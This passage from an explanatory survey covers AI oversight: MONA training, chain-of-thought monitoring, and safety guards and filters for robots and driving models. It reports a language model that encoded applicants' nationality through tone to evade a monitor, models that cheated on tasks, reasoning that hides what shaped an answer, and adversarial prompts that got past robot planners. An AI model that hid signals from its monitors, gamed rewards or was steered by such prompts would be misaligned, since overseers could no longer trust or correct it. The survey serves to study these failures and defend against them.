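One reply to these objections is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can confirm that 20 moves solve a scrambled Rubik's Cube by making the moves, but finding such a short solution is hard. Confirming that no shorter solution exists is also hard, because it requires ruling out every alternative. Checking whether a plan gets a box to dock B is like trying the 20 moves, while checking whether the plan could do any serious harm is more like ruling out every shorter solution. The reply works if the AI can supply evidence that the overseer can assess without trusting the AI. A program can come with a machine-checkable proof, but for a new drug or a business strategy the best evidence is usually a trial, so people have to carry out part of the plan before they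 can judge it.

Another reply is to divide a plan into steps small enough to check one at a time. This assumes that any harm will be visible in at least one step. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found a case in which no single step showed the harm. They trained a language model to handle invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text alone. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

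After ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase its total reward, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. The monitor penalised almost nothing, because the model had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, it described the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the model's performance dropped sharply. The problem appeared only in how the second step used the rewritten applications.

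MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) changes what training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step i to maximise rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ sets the weight of later rewards. MONA maximises only the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Training therefore doesn't reward a first step for secretly helping the second. In the loan experiment, the model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

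Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a diagram of causes and effects. A MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. The approval also has to come from judging the action in advance. When the researchers based it on the decision that a frozen model later made, the model being trained again learned to signal nationality. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing the expected test answers into the code. The researchers therefore recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. For the warehouse robot, that might be the plan or the short program, but it couldn't be one of the 2,400 motor commands.

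MONA would struggle to produce a move like "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, and no overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues still expect that MONA could lead to superhuman performance. That would require overseers to recognise good steps that they wouldn't have thought of. MONA therefore still depends on checking being easier than producing, which brings the dispute back to Yudkowsky's argument.

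### When a model has to reason in text

Besides the output they hand over, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that this text can be more revealing than the answer. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and harmless, but they often reward the reasoning only for the result it produces. Some models have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before cheating on a task.

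A model that only tends to think out loud could stop, so Korbak and colleagues put more weight on tasks that a model can't complete without writing down its reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce each token (a word or part of a word) by passing information up through a fixed number of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes. If a calculation needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, part of it has to pass through the text.

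Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure a model's *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions, that it can perform between one readable point and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, they calculated an upper limit of 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. The limit is 11,662 at the maximum text length, and doubling the text adds only 20. This is little help in estimating how much scheming could fit within the limit, because nobody knows how many operations a deceptive thought takes. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that their version of the measure has grown slowly across models with public weights.

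Other designs weaken or defeat the argument. In a recurrent network, which passes internal values from each token to the next, opaque depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. If a model has a lasting memory that people can't read, its opaque depth has no limit. Opaque depth can also depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma produces text by revising drafts over many steps, and *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable standard model if people can interpret what is carried between steps, and 28.6 times if they can't. The argument doesn't help with a VLA that writes no reasoning.

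Reading a model's plan can also miss harms that take little reasoning, such as sending a box to the wrong dock, because a model can do easy tasks without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, would take long planning, but they leave the question open. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for tests of what models can do without a chain of thought, to establish that they couldn't cause a catastrophe that way.

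A model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with difficult medical diagnoses. They counted the reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without it. To measure the influence of a detail such as the patient's sex, they compared how often the model was right with and without that detail. If the model were right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers with the detail would have depended on it. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which reasoning was necessary, and the model almost never mentioned it.

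Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write out one part of a task, such as converting laboratory values, while something else influences the result without being written down. They expect monitoring to work when the thing being monitored requires long reasoning. Hidden intent often may not require it. A planner might need pages of text to schedule 500 deliveries, but a slight preference for delaying one customer's boxes could affect each choice without appearing in those pages.

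The argument also assumes that the words keep their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect this by default, because models first learn from human writing, but they warn that heavy training on results alone could make the text drift from readable English. Rewarding short or harmless-looking reasoning could hide more of the model's thinking. *AGI Ruin* makes the same point about any detector of bad thoughts, since training against it favours both better thoughts and thoughts that are harder to detect. In the loan experiment, the hidden signal appeared even without such pressure. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, the model still conveyed nationality through tone.

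*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) attributes the effect of shortening to lost information, since reasoning just long enough to solve the task may leave out what a monitor needs. The paper also reports a training method that made models' behaviour easier to predict from their reasoning on three safety benchmarks. Developers can therefore make the reasoning reveal more or less, and a monitor that works on one version of a model may need testing again on the next.

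## Robot experiments that check the plan, and whether motion follows it

Researchers can compare a robot's written plan with the movement that follows it. Some experiments test whether an automatic check can stop dangerous plans. Others test whether the robot's movements depend on its plan at all, because approving a plan achieves little if they don't.

### A guard between the planner and the robot

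*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan checker called RoboGuard and tests it on a small wheeled robot. The robot's planner is a language model that answers a request with a list of commands, such as `goto` a region or `inspect` an object. The planner uses a map that the robot builds as it drives. The map is a graph of regions and objects, and its links show the routes between regions and which objects the robot can reach from each region.

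Before the robot starts, its designer gives the guard a description of the commands and a few rules in ordinary words. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and stay out of hazardous areas. A second language model turns these rules into formulas for the current map. This model never receives the user's request, so an adversarial prompt can't reach it directly. It goes through the rules one at a time, writes out its reasoning, and updates the formulas as the map changes.

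The formulas use linear temporal logic. In one trial the map showed a person in a region called `ground_21`, and the model wrote this formula:

```
G(!goto(ground_21))
```

`G` means "at every step" and `!` means "not", so no step of the plan may send the robot to `ground_21`. The plan is a sequence of the same commands that the formula uses, so the guard can compare the two without interpreting any English. Software converts the formulas into a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states that reads the plan one command at a time. This formula needs only two states. The automaton starts in an accepting state and moves permanently to a rejecting state if it reads `goto(ground_21)`. If the automaton is in an accepting state after the last command, the robot receives the plan. Otherwise, the guard substitutes a plan that satisfies the formulas, which could be to stand still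 if the formulas contain only prohibitions.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the guard's output always satisfies the formula for every rule, whatever plan the first model proposes. The theorem guarantees safety only if the formulas capture what the designer meant by the rules, and the language model that writes them can make mistakes.

This condition is hard to meet partly because the formulas describe commands, not the robot's position. In the warehouse, `goto("dock_B")` takes the robot through the corridor without naming it, so a formula that bans `goto("corridor")` would let that command pass. The route planner would need its own record of the ban. Doorways raise a similar problem. To stop the robot from blocking one, the model wrote this:

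```
G(goto(doorway_1) -> F(!goto(doorway_1)))
```

The arrow means "implies" and `F` means "at this step or a later one". The automaton rejects a plan that ends with `goto(doorway_1)`. But it would accept a plan in which the robot drives to the doorway and then answers the user's question while still standing there, because the second command isn't `goto(doorway_1)`.

### What the guard stopped and what it missed

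The main test covered seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as hitting a person, blocking an emergency exit and spying on someone. The researchers worded each one in ten ways, which gave 70 harmful requests. They tried every request in three simulated settings with randomised maps: small indoor, large indoor and outdoor. That made 210 trials for each way of prompting the robot.

When the researchers made the requests plainly, the planner refused nearly all of them, and the robot carried out an unsafe plan in only 1.3% of trials. With adversarial prompts, it did so in 92.3%. The guard cut this to 2.3%, about 5 trials in 210. When attackers could refine their prompts against the guarded robot, they succeeded in 2.5% of trials if they saw only the guard's decisions, and in 5.2% if they also saw its formulas, its reasoning and the map.

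The guard didn't block any of the safe tasks, but these were jobs such as inspecting a plant, counting chairs or finding a lost computer. None required the robot to approach a person or find a tool. In the trial with `ground_21`, the formulas banned the robot from inspecting any person, a knife, a hammer or a drill, so it presumably couldn't help a worker find a lost hammer. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the guard handles legitimate jobs that come close to what the rules forbid.

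A designer can change the rules for such jobs. In a smaller test of a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders. The robot could then carry out all its safe tasks, including checking on injured people, and adversarial prompts succeeded in 2.5% of trials.

On the real robot, adversarial prompts produced unsafe behaviour for all 35 harmful requests without the guard and for none with it. But 35 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, so they don't show that the guard works better in reality than in simulation. In one of these trials, the robot was told to find a person and drive into them, but its map was empty at first. The guard let it explore, then wrote a new formula and blocked the approach when a person appeared on the map.

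The automaton applies its formulas exactly, so the remaining failures came from formulas that were missing or wrong. Some missing formulas concerned the order of events, and others depended on subtle meanings, such as recognising that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In tests set in an office building, attacks succeeded in 4.3% of trials with the written reasoning and 12.8% without it. When the researchers made the model's word choices more random, the rate without reasoning rose to 25.7%, while the rate with reasoning didn't change. The logic was the same in all these tests, so the differences came entirely from the translation of rules into formulas.

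Ravichandran and colleagues list three limits of their method. A badly wrong map would cause safety failures. Larger maps and longer lists of rules will be harder for the second model to handle. Temporal logic may also be unsuitable when safety depends on dynamics, such as speed and braking distance. Filters on motor commands handle those cases better. Each check takes one language model query and about 4,300 tokens, so the method suits plans better than motor commands.

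Checks made before execution can also miss violations that happen during it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (*Harnessing Embodied Agents*, 2026) compared their own system, which keeps monitoring as the robot acts, with five simpler designs in simulation, including an imitation of RoboGuard. The designs with a policy check were equally good at filtering actions beforehand. During execution, the new system detected 61.3% of violations, missing more than a third even though it was built to catch them. The imitation detected none because it had no check at that stage. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the real RoboGuard, which repeats its check as the map changes.

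### Using the plan to choose the movement

The robot used to test RoboGuard carried out approved commands with conventional navigation software. VLAs carry out commands less reliably, and in Wu and colleagues' experiments they often failed at the movement even when the plan was right.

Wu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require retraining the VLA. Their VLA alternates between writing and moving. Each time it writes, it lists all the steps of the task, the steps already done and the next step. The new method then works in three stages:

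1. *Sample.* The VLA generates ten different action sequences for the next step. They differ because its output is partly random.
2. *Predict.* Each sequence runs in its own copy of a simulator. This happens alongside the first stage, since the VLA needs a new camera image before it can choose its next action.
3. *Verify.* A vision-language model, GPT-4o, compares images from before and after the movement and judges whether the robot has achieved the step. The robot uses the first sequence that passes.

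The researchers trained VLAs on three sets of demonstrations and ran 50 trials of each task. "New combinations" are tasks that join skills the VLA had learned separately, such as putting two familiar objects in a basket together for the first time. The larger training sets came with more of these tasks, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Training set | Familiar tasks, no check | Familiar tasks, with check | New combinations, no check | New combinations, with check |
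|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 92% | 96% | 18% | 16% |
| Medium | 86% | 94% | 23% | 26% |
| Largest | 89% | 97% | 38% | 53% |

With the largest training set, the check raised success by 8 percentage points on familiar tasks and by 15 on new combinations, where it also beat the earlier methods. With the smallest set, it didn't help on new combinations. The method can only choose among the movement sequences the VLA produces. If each sequence has an independent chance p of achieving the step, the probability that at least one of ten achieves it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. This is 89% when p is 20%, but 18% when p is 2%. On one of the hardest new tasks, putting both the milk and the tomato sauce in the basket, the VLA succeeded in 2% of trials without the check and 4% with it.

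Mistakes by the verifier also matter more when good sequences are rare. If a share p of the sequences are good, and the verifier accepts a share s of the good ones and a share f of the bad ones, the chance that an accepted sequence is good is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f). With s = 90% and f = 10%, this is 69% when p is 20% and 16% when p is 2%. These error rates are invented for illustration, but Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was holding an object, especially when something hid it from view.

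All these results come from simulation, which makes the method look better than it would on a real robot. The simulator that predicted each outcome was also the world the robot acted in, so the predictions were exact. Once a sequence passed, the researchers simply set every copy of the simulator to the state that sequence had reached. A real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and would have to reproduce the predicted movement. Speed is another obstacle because GPT-4o took 7 to 10 seconds for each judgement, although running the judgements in the background kept the average computing time to about a third of a second per step.

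The verifier receives images only from the start and end of a movement, so it could accept a sequence in which the arm hits someone's hand on the way to the basket. A rule against such contact is a safety property, and checking it requires observing the whole movement. The verifier also compares the result only with the plan, so if the plan names the wrong object, the check makes the robot more likely to pick that object up.

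### Agreement between text and movement

Several newer experiments use driving VLAs, which describe the scene and a planned manoeuvre, then produce a trajectory, a list of points for the car to follow. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) measured how often the manoeuvre matched the trajectory in about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. Another AI model judged each case. In a pilot study, it agreed with the majority of human judges in 83 of 94 comparisons of manoeuvre and trajectory.

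After learning from demonstrations alone, the VLA produced a trajectory that matched its stated manoeuvre 60.1% of the time. Further training to reduce trajectory errors raised this to 73.6%. When the researchers also rewarded consistency, agreement rose to 82.5%, which still left a mismatch in more than a sixth of cases. Trajectory errors were then about 5% larger than with the error-only training.

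The mismatch was worse in emergencies. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The best VLA responded properly in both its text and its trajectory in only 7.6% of cases. Faced with a cyclist, one VLA wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving VLA, wrote that it would yield but planned to steer without braking. None of the VLAs had trained on generated images, which may partly explain the low scores. The VLAs only planned trajectories for recorded scenes, so the test doesn't show whether they would have corrected themselves a moment later.

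A VLA's text can agree perfectly with its driving without controlling the car. Suppose a VLA brakes because its cameras detect brake lights, and separately writes "slow down for the car ahead". The text and the trajectory agree, but changing the sentence to "keep going" wouldn't change the trajectory. Foutter and colleagues prove that if the text determines the trajectory, step by step, then a perfect judge will find the two consistent. The converse is false, because the trajectory may come from calculations that bypass the text. Training for consistency doesn't ensure that the text controls the car either, since a VLA can earn the reward by changing its sentence to fit its driving.

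### Changing the text to see whether the movement changes

Researchers can directly test whether movement depends on the text by editing the text, keeping everything else the same, and measuring any change in the movement. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving VLAs in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. One kind of edit replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with a statement that the path was clear.

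A VLA might react to any change of wording, whatever it means. The researchers therefore also tried a paraphrase that kept the original meaning, and calculated

Δ = d(edited) − d(paraphrased),

where d is the distance between the new trajectory and the one that the VLA produced from its original text. If Δ is near zero, changing the decision had no more effect than rewording it. They found that changes of meaning moved the trajectories only a little compared with blanking out the cameras. In one of the four VLAs, the text reaches the trajectory planner only through a compressed code, so a weak link there is less surprising.

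Other driving studies also found that a model's reasoning can have little effect on the path it plans. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave VLAs contradictory reasons for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The trajectories were nearly identical as long as the VLAs had the camera images or the car's recent motion. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with different kinds of information. Removing the reasoning made little difference to their driving plans, but removing data about the car's motion and route made the plans much worse.

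These results fit the earlier point, also made in *ARC* (2026), that training doesn't force a VLA to rely on its plan. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) adds that in some designs the trajectory doesn't explicitly depend on the text, so the text may be an explanation after the fact.

However, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When Reasoning Helps Action* that correcting a VLA's text can improve its driving. They trained a separate model to predict, while the VLA is still writing, whether its finished reasoning will be correct. If the reasoning seems likely to be wrong, their method steers the VLA towards better words. They applied the method to Alpamayo 1.5 and to DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm.

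For Alpamayo 1.5, the rate of correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In one scene, the VLA was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow, but its text mentioned the green light for traffic going straight. With corrected text, it slowed to a stop. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the method cut the collision rate by 30.4%. Some of this reduction could be luck, because the researchers selected drives on which the original VLA had strayed far from the reference route, and even an unchanged VLA might do better on a second attempt. But the method also outperformed an alternative that should have benefited from the same luck, which was to write four texts and act on the best one.

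This result and the weak effects that Manalu and colleagues found, partly in the same VLA, can both be right. Blanking the cameras is such a drastic change that a shift in the trajectory could look small by comparison and still determine whether the vehicle stops or drives on. Karnik and colleagues also focused on cases where the reasoning seemed to be going wrong and a correction could help most.

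The robot arm's text became more accurate, but its success rate on the tasks stayed about the same. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct choices of action rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. A supervisor who corrected this robot's plan would improve the plan without changing the movement much.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) argues that rewriting a robot's reasoning corrects the robot only if its later actions depend on the content. The paper also tested DeepThinkVLA and, according to Karnik and colleagues, found that its actions depended on which objects the text named, but not on the order of the steps or on spatial words. A reviewer might therefore be able to correct "soup" to "butter" in such a robot's plan, but might not be able to rely on adding "wait before entering the corridor".

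### Training the movement to follow the text

Developers can also directly train a model to move as its text describes. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a VLA state how the gripper should move, whether it should open or close, and where it should end up in the camera image. For each situation, they sampled eight short action sequences and rewarded those that matched the stated movement and that, according to a learned prediction, would bring the gripper to the stated point.

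This stage trained only the part of the system that selects the starting point for generating an action, so training couldn't raise the reward by changing the VLA's text. The gripper's action matched the text in 91.8% of cases after training, up from 69.8%, and the average error in position fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres. The success rate rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on one set of simulated tasks and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another. At run time, the VLA needs to generate only one sequence, whereas Wu and colleagues' method samples ten and has a second model judge them.

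The training also made corrections more useful. In a simulated flower-arranging task, Zhang and colleagues had another AI model correct the VLA's text when it went wrong. The corrections raised the success rate from 24% to 52% without the special training, and from 26% to 66% with it. An overseer needs the robot's motion to follow the corrected text, but so far the VLA has learned to follow only the lowest level of text, which is mostly numbers, such as distances and angles, for the next eight actions. Zhang and colleagues leave subgoals and longer plans to future work.

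Some developers are moving away from readable text, partly because reasoning in words is too slow for real-time driving. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* describes a shift towards reasoning in trajectories. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025), a VLA considers possible actions and their predicted results before choosing a trajectory. It encodes the actions in the same symbols as the trajectory, and it encodes the predictions in learned internal codes. This could tie the reasoning more closely to the driving, but it leaves no text for a reviewer to read or a guard like RoboGuard to check. An overseer would have to decode the proposed actions and test them as trajectories, which is closer to checking motor commands than to reading a plan.

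## Robot experiments that check motor commands

A check on motor commands tests a robot's movement directly, so it doesn't depend on whether the movement follows the robot's text. Most of the recent experiments of this kind correct a VLA's commands with a control barrier function. Others use a detector that warns when a run is going wrong.

A robot can finish its task and still hit things on the way. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six published models that steer a simulated robot through buildings by following written directions. Depending on the model, 38.5% to 56.8% of the runs that reached the goal included contact with an obstacle. The usual simulator setting lets the robot slide along whatever it hits. When they turned sliding off, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points.

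### How a barrier function limits a command

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. For an arm that works near a bottle, h can simply be the gap in metres between the gripper and the bottle. The filter permits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where dh/dt is the rate at which the command would change h, and α is a positive constant that the designer picks. The gap may shrink, but no faster than α times its current size. Far from the bottle almost any command passes, and the limit tightens as the gripper gets closer.

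If the gap is 0.05 metres and α is 10 per second, the gap may shrink by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 metres a second. If the VLA proposes to approach at 0.8 metres a second, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5. At a gap of 0.02 metres, the limit would be 0.2 metres a second. A gripper that always moves at the limit has a gap of 0.05e^(−10t) metres after t seconds, which is less than a millimetre after 0.4 seconds but never reaches zero. By the same reasoning, if h starts at a positive value h₀ and always meets the condition, it can't fall below h₀e^(−αt), so the robot stays safe.

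Many commands may meet the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the VLA's proposal. It solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where u_VLA is the proposed command and u the one the robot will carry out. If the proposal is already permitted, the filter leaves it alone. If the VLA proposes 0.8 metres a second towards the bottle and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the first number to 0.5 and keeps the second, because sideways motion doesn't close the gap.

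The proof has to allow for the short time that a real robot holds each command. At 20 commands a second, the gripper in the example moves 2.5 centimetres before the next command, which is half of its gap. With α above 20, it could use up the whole gap and hit the bottle between two checks. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) therefore uses a version for separate steps, in which h at the next step must be at least (1 − γ) times its present value, with γ no greater than 1. The example corresponds to γ = 0.5 and also assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. For a heavy machine, h would have to account for the braking distance.

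### A proved guarantee and the collisions that remained

The calculation requires a value for h, but a VLA only receives camera images and an instruction. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS that calculates h from images and can be added to an existing VLA without retraining. At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the instruction and a view of the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre as probable errors, then fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the main cluster. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and h is the distance between the two.

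Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if it starts clear of it and the two ellipsoids enclose the gripper and the obstacle. They tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they made by adding obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks. Each task has two versions, one with the obstacle near the target object and one with it directly in the arm's path. They ran each of the 32 scenarios 50 times, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

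The VLA was π0.5, a widely used model from the company Physical Intelligence. When it could both move and rotate the gripper, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because without AEGIS, the robot often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target object. The correction took 0.356 milliseconds per step, far less than the 50 milliseconds between commands.

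SafeLIBERO counts a task as completed even if the robot hit something along the way, so the completion and collision rates don't show how often the robot completed a task without a collision. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reported this figure after rerunning AEGIS with a different model to name the obstacle. The robot completed the task without a collision in 49.75% of episodes with AEGIS, compared with 15.06% with no filter. The collision rate with AEGIS was 30.75%, close to the original result.

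Nearly a third of episodes included a collision despite the proof. The proof is sound, but its assumptions often didn't hold. Hu and colleagues found that the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, that the detector sometimes gave the wrong location for the right object, and that discarding points could make an obstacle look smaller than it was. The proof also covers only the gripper, so the forearm could knock over a bottle that the gripper had avoided.

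Agarwal and Raghunathan's experiments roughly show how much each cause matters. A filter that protected only the gripper and relied on cameras had collisions in 31.31% of episodes. With the obstacle's exact shape and position, taken from the simulator, the rate was 21.94%. When the filter also covered the wrist and forearm, the rate fell to 14.44%. Some of the remaining collisions probably involved the elbow and upper arm, which this filter doesn't cover. The filter also has to estimate how the forearm will move when the gripper follows a command, because a separate controller determines that movement. SafeLIBERO also counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, which can happen without the robot touching it.

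AEGIS also lowered the success rate on the longest tasks from 54.3% to 46.3%, although the share of collision-free episodes rose from 16.5% to 59.8%. Hu and colleagues explain that a correction can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training demonstrations, such as high above the table. The VLA may then behave erratically and never get back to the task. English and colleagues point out that long tasks make this worse because the arm has to pass the obstacle several times, and each correction takes it further from what the VLA learned.

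### What later filters repaired

English and colleagues tried to solve this by correcting the movement while the VLA is still generating it. π0.5 produces ten commands at a time by refining random numbers over ten rounds, a process called flow matching. After each round, their method calculates where the unfinished commands would take the gripper. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the method makes the smallest change that fixes it, and the VLA continues refining from the corrected version. The VLA can then adapt the rest of the movement to the detour, which can begin several commands before the obstacle.

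On the long tasks, the success rate was 76.75%, against 43.75% for AEGIS in the version of the test where the gripper can't rotate. English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them with cameras, so the comparison favours the new method. But the two had similar collision rates on these tasks, 17.5% and 20.4%, which suggests that most of the gain came from the VLA recovering better after a correction. The higher success rate came with longer episodes, which averaged 300 steps instead of 262.

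Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter models the gripper, wrist and forearm as five ellipsoids, each with its own condition in the same optimisation. With camera-based perception, it cut collisions from 31.31% to 25.19%. It didn't significantly change how often the robot finished the task, or how often it finished without a collision. Much of the added safety came from episodes in which the robot neither collided nor finished the task, which rose from 1.5% without a filter to 21.94% with this one. In tests on a small physical arm, the robot touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. It completed the task in 13 runs without the filter and 11 with it.

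With more conditions, there may be no command that meets them all. Agarwal and Raghunathan's system then carries out the VLA's original command, so the guarantee lapses when the robot has the least room to maneuver. Some aircraft would instead switch to a backup controller.

AEGIS locates its obstacle only once, at the start, so it offers little protection if the obstacle moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter called KNOWS that updates the positions at every step. Querying a vision-language model each time about which objects to avoid would be too slow, so KNOWS uses the VLA's own attention instead. In π0.5, one attention head, a component that weighs parts of the image, reliably points to the object the VLA is about to approach. KNOWS exempts that object and treats everything else on the table as an obstacle.

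When obstacles moved, KNOWS had collisions in 27% of episodes, compared with 71% for a filter that used exact starting positions and never updated them. When obstacles were stationary, KNOWS mostly did worse than that filter. On long tasks with an obstacle in the arm's path, for example, it had collisions in 39.5% of episodes, compared with 14.0% for the filter. If no safe command exists, KNOWS stops the robot. Reading the attention head takes under a millisecond, but object tracking and other steps bring the total to 49 milliseconds, just short enough to fit between commands.

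*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, November 2026) addresses another weakness. The nearest safe command keeps the gripper away from an obstacle but doesn't steer it around, so the gripper can hover at the edge while the VLA keeps pushing forward. The method checks whether the VLA's next commands lead into the obstacle. If they do, it picks a route to the left or right, with one point each for entering the detour, leaving it and rejoining the original path. The optimisation then also favours commands that head for the next point, while the safety condition stays as strict as before.

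The share of episodes completed without a collision rose from 47.19% to 49.69%. That is 8 more successes in 320 episodes, which could easily be chance. The method did much better than AEGIS on tasks that involve putting items in a basket (55.0% against 41.25%) but worse on a group of tasks that includes placing a bowl on a stove (67.5% against 73.75%).

The table compares each change with the simpler filter that the same researchers used as a baseline. The rows can't be compared with each other because the baselines were given different information about the obstacles, and the obstacles in the third row move.

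| Change to the filter | Collisions, baseline | Collisions, with change | Tasks finished, baseline | Tasks finished, with change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction while the VLA generates commands | 22% | 17% | 68% | 82% |
| Cover for wrist and forearm | 31% | 25% | 66% | 62% |
| New obstacle positions at every step | 71% | 27% | 64% | 69% |
| Route around the obstacle | 35% | 31% | 63% | 65% |

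Each filter addresses a different cause of failure, and none of the four papers tests them all together. The second and third are partly compatible, since Agarwal and Raghunathan's full system also follows moving obstacles by tracking points in the image, which takes little compute.

### Detectors that predict failure

A barrier function needs an obstacle to measure, but many failures don't involve one, such as the gripper closing on nothing or the arm stalling halfway. At each moment of a run, a failure detector scores how likely the run is to fail, and an overseer can stop the robot when the score passes a threshold.

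One source for such a score is the VLA's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from images to commands. SAFE, a method from 2025, trains a classifier on the activations from runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, published in October, get by without failed runs. They fit a simple linear formula that estimates from the activations how much of the task remains, using successful runs only. If r(t) is the estimate at time t, and a successful run takes μ seconds on average, the score is

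s(t) = r(t) − (1 − t/μ).

When a task normally takes 20 seconds, half of it should remain after 10 seconds. If the formula estimates that 90% remains, the score is 0.4, and a high enough score raises the alarm.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested both methods on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. When comparing a failed run with a successful one, Progress Probes gave the failed run the higher score 91% of the time, and the two versions of SAFE did so 92% and 93% of the time. An overseer also needs the warning early, so the next table shows the share of failed runs that each detector had caught by a given point, with thresholds that raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs.

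| Detector | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | End of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory of earlier steps | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier steps | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

All three missed most failures in the first half of the run and about a quarter or more over the whole run. Such detection may be good enough to call a person over to a stuck robot, but it comes too late to save a glass that the robot dropped in the first few seconds.

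Some of the late catches by Progress Probes may be due to elapsed time rather than the activations. After 30 seconds of a 20-second task, the expected share remaining is −50%, so the score is 0.5 even if the formula's estimate of the share remaining is zero. Any very slow run will therefore trigger the alarm eventually. A run that goes wrong on schedule, such as one that delivers the wrong box on time, would not be expected to raise the score.

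The attention head that KNOWS uses may give an earlier warning. Park and colleagues recorded it in 80 runs of long tasks. Using only data from before the robot first picked something up, or from the first third of the run if that was shorter, they could rank a successful run above a failed one 89% of the time. The more closely the VLA attended to the right object, the more likely it was to succeed. They tested the signal on only one group of tasks and haven't yet used it to stop a robot.

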